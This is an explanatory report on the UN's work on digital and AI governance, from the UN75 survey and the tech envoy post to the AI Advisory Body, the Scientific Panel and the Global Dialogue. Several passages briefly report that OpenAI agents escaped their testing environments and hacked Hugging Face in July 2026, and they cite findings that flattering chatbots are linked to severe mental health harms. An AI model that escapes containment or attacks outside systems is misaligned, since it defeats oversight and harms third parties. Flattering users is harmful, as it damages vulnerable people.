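The survey asked which global trends would most affect the future, and respondents could pick up to three from a list of eleven. It had no question about AI, but "risks arising from new technologies" came fourth with 24%, almost level with nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Climate change and the environment came first with 50%. Concern about technology was highest in Oceania (29%) and sub-Saharan Africa (28%), and lowest in Latin America and the Caribbean (19%).

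From April the office also asked what the world should prioritise to recover from the pandemic. Universal access to digital technologies came last of twelve options, with 16%. This is awkward for Hochschild, who had called connectivity the first, second and third priority. But respondents could again choose only three options, and healthcare and clean water were likely to rank higher in a pandemic. People who can fill in an online survey also already have internet access, and the office's text-message and offline versions probably did not remove this bias. In the least developed group of countries, 21% chose digital access, compared with 10% in the most developed group.

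Participants in the dialogues liked how technology helped people communicate across borders, but worried about unethical uses, the digital divide and the future of work. They suggested stronger privacy laws, protection for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and a mechanism for regularly reviewing developments in digital technology.

The survey's main weakness is that people chose whether to take part, which a larger sample doesn't fix. Of the 1.2 million responses in the final analysis, 58% came from people with education beyond secondary school and 45% from people aged 16 to 30. Sub-Saharan Africa, with about a seventh of the world's population, supplied a third of the responses, while Eastern and South-eastern Asia, with almost a third of the population, supplied 11%. People who dislike the UN may also be less likely to answer its survey, so the reported figure of 97% who consider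 international cooperation important is probably too high.

Hochschild's office used the polls to cross-check the survey, and they are better evidence than the survey itself. Pew, for example, found that a median of 65% across its 14 countries saw cyberattacks from other countries as a major threat. But the pollsters asked different questions from those in the survey, and in 12 of Edelman's countries the sample represented only internet users. The polls therefore can't confirm the survey's ranking of technology risks.

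### The digital commitment in the declaration

On 21 September 2020, member states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020), which contains twelve commitments. The seventh is "We will improve digital cooperation". In the declaration, member states warned that improper or malicious use of digital technology can increase insecurity, undermine human rights and worsen inequality. They agreed that a shared vision on digital cooperation, and digital trust and security, must remain priorities. They also promised to ensure "safe and affordable digital access for all" and offered the UN as a platform for all stakeholders to discuss these matters.

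The paragraph sets no deadline and creates no new body, and the declaration does not mention AI. It is much weaker than the Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation that the 2019 Panel had suggested. A request near the end for Guterres to report back within a year with recommendations on all the commitments was more useful in practice.

Governments agreed on the text of this declaration in July 2020, when Hochschild's office had about 300,000 survey responses. Roughly a million people answered too late to affect the text, though negotiators did have the office's early findings from April. The Institute for Integrated Transitions, a non-profit that works on conflict and peacebuilding, overstated the connection when it later described the consultation as "concluding in" the declaration.

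### What Hochschild concluded from UN75

On the day governments adopted the declaration, Hochschild wrote that the findings showed "remarkable unity" across ages, regions and social groups. Climate change and the environment did come first among long-term threats in every region, but 73% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean chose it, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa.

He concluded that people wanted better international cooperation but not "more of the same", and that they wanted a more transparent, accountable and effective UN that gave a larger role to young people, civil society and business. In July he had told Lieberman that the UN still broadly reflected the power structures of 75 years earlier, and that his contemporaries risked going down in history as the "me first, now first" generation. By January 2021 he was telling reporters that at least half of respondents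 saw the UN as "rather remote", so it needed to do much more outreach (Devex's *UN is necessary but still abstract for most people, public surveys show*).

These are conclusions about the UN as an institution. He did not draw a lesson about governing technology in his September article or in Devex's account of the January briefings. But his view that companies, civil society and governments should all have a say fits what he had been telling technology audiences since 2018.

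### After the UN

After leaving the UN, Hochschild became a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Integrated Transitions. GESDA lists him as a special adviser at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A few English and Spanish searches covering these organisations found no signed work by him on AI governance after 2021.

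## What became of the tech envoy post and the AI proposals after 2020?

The tech envoy post and the AI proposals both survived, but they changed a great deal. The envoy's donor-funded office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025. Guterres formed the AI advisory body in October 2023, more than three years after he proposed it. Governments have since created a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI. None of these bodies can make binding rules or inspect AI companies.

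### How the envoy post came about

The post was only a possibility in the 2018 Strategy. The 2019 Panel's members then suggested that an envoy could look out for problems that needed more cooperation, lightly coordinate the groups working on them, and advise the Secretary-General. In November 2019 Guterres told the IGF that he would "soon" appoint someone to work with governments, industry and civil society, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be*. He confirmed the plan in the Roadmap.

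By the time Guterres announced the appointment on 22 January 2021, the envoy's main job was to carry out the Roadmap. The UN said the envoy would also "complement" the technology work of other UN bodies, but did not mention any authority over them.

Donations, not the regular UN budget, paid for the post. POLITICO saw a fundraising proposal from July 2020 that put the cost of the envoy's office at about $3.3 million. Donations from governments and foundations had also paid for the UN's earlier technology work, and two of the foundations, Gates and Alibaba, had ties to the Panel's co-chairs. This funding let Guterres start without asking member states to approve a budget, but it also made the office less secure. PassBlue's sources said that when he later looked for a new envoy, the preferred candidate would bring funding or persuade the General Assembly to pay.

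### Objections to the selection

The appointment surprised many diplomats. Governments had nominated several people better known in technology policy, including Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia; Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician; and Gill. Former staff and diplomats told POLITICO that the UN interviewed none of them. Some countries had wanted an outsider, and several European governments had hoped for an envoy who would push for regulation.

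Civil society groups led by Access Now had asked for a transparent process in October 2020, and Access Now said it never got an answer. APC had also asked for someone with technology expertise, but it still congratulated Hochschild in January and called his knowledge of development and human rights an asset. Hochschild tweeted that he was "a relative newcomer to the tech field". He had by then worked on technology policy for about four years, which was probably enough for coordinating the Roadmap but prepared him less well for advising on AI itself.

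A diplomat in Geneva complained that Hochschild had helped create the position he then filled. The complaint is partly fair. Hochschild's former staff told POLITICO that he raised money for the post and lobbied governments to create it, and part of the UN75 budget paid the people setting up the office. His digital unit also wrote a confidential proposal for the post, according to PassBlue. But he did not invent it, since Guterres had mentioned it in 2018 and publicly promised it a year later. An open competition would have answered much of the objection, because Hochschild could have won it on his record.

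### Leave and departure

On 27 January 2021, five days after the appointment, the UN put Hochschild on paid leave while it investigated workplace harassment complaints against him. Reuters reported that three women had complained, and PassBlue later put the number at four. Hochschild denied any wrongdoing. Guterres's office said he had not known about the allegations when he appointed Hochschild, although POLITICO found that one of Guterres's aides had known in December 2020 that a complaint was likely. The investigators reported to UN management in August 2021, and Hochschild challenged their findings, which the UN had not published by the end of the year. In December 2021 the UN decided not to renew his contract. He appealed, and the UN extended the contract by a month, to 31 January 2022.

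### From Spatolisano to Gill

Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Italian official in the UN's economic and social department, ran the envoy's office in the meantime. PassBlue reported that Guterres apparently couldn't name a successor until the investigation was over. The office therefore had an acting head for almost a year and a half, and its initial funding lasted only until the end of 2021.

In June 2022 Guterres appointed Gill, who had run the 2019 Panel's secretariat, to the post. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that his office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, and describes it as the central hub for coordinating digital policy, including AI, across the UN. By July 2026 Gill was an Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies (Xinhua, *Global conference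 calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

### The AI Advisory Body

Unlike the advisory body in the Roadmap, Guterres's UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had members who served in a personal capacity and did not represent governments or organisations. They called the conclusions in their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a majority consensus, so individual members did not necessarily agree with every point.

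Their main complaint was that most countries had no part in decisions about AI. They looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN, such as the G7's and the OECD's. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were parties to all seven, while 118 countries were parties to none. The sample is a little unfair because most countries cannot join the G7, but those 118 countries had few other forums where they could take part in decisions about AI.

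The members made seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel to publish a yearly survey of what AI can do, its risks, and where researchers agree or need to know more.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year, where governments and others would compare rules and voluntarily report serious AI incidents.
3. A standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI systems, and to find gaps.
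4. A network to help countries develop skills and expertise.
5. A global fund for AI.
6. A global framework for AI data.
7. A small AI office near the Secretary-General, to hold the other parts together.

They also discussed an international AI agency but did not make it one of the seven.

The standards exchange comes closest to the 2019 Panel's idea of audits and certification. It would have to start by defining terms, since standards bodies had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". An auditor examining a bank's lending system could use the exchange to look up a definition and a suitable test. The exchange would not certify the system, and the auditor would still need the bank's cooperation or a regulator's order.

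### The Global Digital Compact

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement. The compact committed them to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details in General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. The dialogue became annual instead of twice-yearly, and the resolution provided no new money for it from the regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij note that the dialogue therefore depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations, much as the tech envoy's office did at the start.

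### The Scientific Panel on AI

The Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Guterres recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United Nations reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with two abstentions, and that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

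The members assess evidence, publish an annual report, present their findings at each Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and write shorter briefs on particular topics. They produced a preliminary report in three months, in time for the July 2026 meeting in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the findings. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The members also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

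Bengio and Ressa warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. They nevertheless made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the work of the Scientific Panel on AI. This should help keep governments that disagree about policy reading the same report, but it leaves them the hardest part, which is deciding how much to do on incomplete evidence.

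The briefs may prove more useful than the annual report because they can follow events closely. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Scientific Panel on AI had published an account of the incident by September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

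### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. Participants meet for two days a year and do not negotiate treaties. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. On either count, far more countries took part than in any of the initiatives that the AI Advisory Body had compared.

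Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Poorer countries outnumber the countries that build advanced AI, so the governments' ranking may simply reflect what most of them lack.

The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, published in September, in which they saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two as that AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern it. Few people would disagree with either. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance",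 which covers most of what governments would have to settle.

The second meeting, the last that the General Assembly has mandated so far, will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for September 2027.

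### The United States and China

The United States opposes a governing role for the UN in AI. At the vote on the Scientific Panel on AI, the US representative called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. A week later, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

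The United States still sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, though no senior official. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). By October, the United States and China also had a narrow agreement on AI incidents, outside the UN bodies.

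China voted for the Scientific Panel on AI. It is also building a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China can support the UN and run its own organisation, but the new body could draw attention and money away from the UN's.

Other governments disagree too. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57 (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The United States objected because it thought the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU objected because it thought Russia was trying to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive talks had started. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, so the vote does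 not show that 57 countries oppose a UN role.

### How much of this goes back to the Roadmap?

The AI Advisory Body has the clearest link to the Roadmap. Its members wrote that Guterres had "initially proposed" the body there. The Global Digital Compact also has a documented link to the Roadmap. Guterres proposed the Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, where he wrote of "building on the recommendations of the road map" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*). The United Nations (2026) traces the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to a commitment in the Compact. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington information centre, calls the Scientific Panel on AI the "direct product" of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's high-level body.

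Negotiators had already put a scientific panel and an annual dialogue into the first draft of the Compact on 1 April 2024, five months before the AI Advisory Body published its final report. They may have taken the ideas from the body's interim report or from conversations with its members, but they did not wait for its final recommendations.

Other connections are only resemblances. The 2019 Panel's three models also included open annual meetings without binding powers, but the IGF had held such meetings years earlier. The AI Advisory Body cited the UN's expert bodies on climate change and atomic radiation as precedents for a scientific panel. Its members also compared the policy dialogue to UN climate conferences, where governments discuss climate scientists' findings. The Roadmap does not pair a scientific panel with a political forum in this way.

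The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the AI Advisory Body better than the Roadmap does. Only five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In May 2023 Guterres again proposed an AI advisory body, in a policy brief for the Compact, and by October it existed. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI. This does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, but a proposal that had been available since 2020 does not easily explain such a jump.

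Diplomacy outside the UN probably helped too. In 2023, the G7 issued a statement on AI, and Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park produced a declaration. Both gave the countries left out a reason to want their own forum. The Roadmap gave Guterres a proposal he could revive quickly, but he would probably have set up something similar in 2023 without it.

### Are these bodies too weak?

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build and test the most advanced models. Britain and the United States already test such models under voluntary agreements with the companies. He wants the UN to set up a small evaluation unit and invite the companies to extend those agreements to it, so that other countries get the same assurance. He bases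 the proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency. Both were involved in the AI Advisory Body, and they regard the new UN bodies as a serious start. Their agency would support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting and help governments learn to regulate, but it would not license every model. They would begin with a coalition of willing countries, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

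Defenders of the present arrangement put more weight on who takes part. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with companies and the public. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative welcomes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs because it moves attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate. At a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called Geneva the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

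Accascina is right that nobody at the UN can check what a company reports about its own model. His plan is modest enough to try, but it depends on companies in the United States and China, whose governments, he admits, show little interest in outside inspection. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because nuclear inspectors rely on legal agreements with states, while an evaluation unit that relied on invitations would lose access whenever a company or its government changed its mind. Chesterman and Hall's coalition could start without American and Chinese consent, but it would then have little access to the most important laboratories.

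A modest role is therefore about all the UN can get from its members for now. Governments agreed by consensus on a forum without negotiations, but a year later they split over a draft on the UN's role, even though it created no regulator. That is a good reason not to expect an inspectorate soon, but the critics' worry about speed remains. The OpenAI agents escaped in the same month as the Geneva meeting, and governments there had no shared procedure for responding to such an incident.
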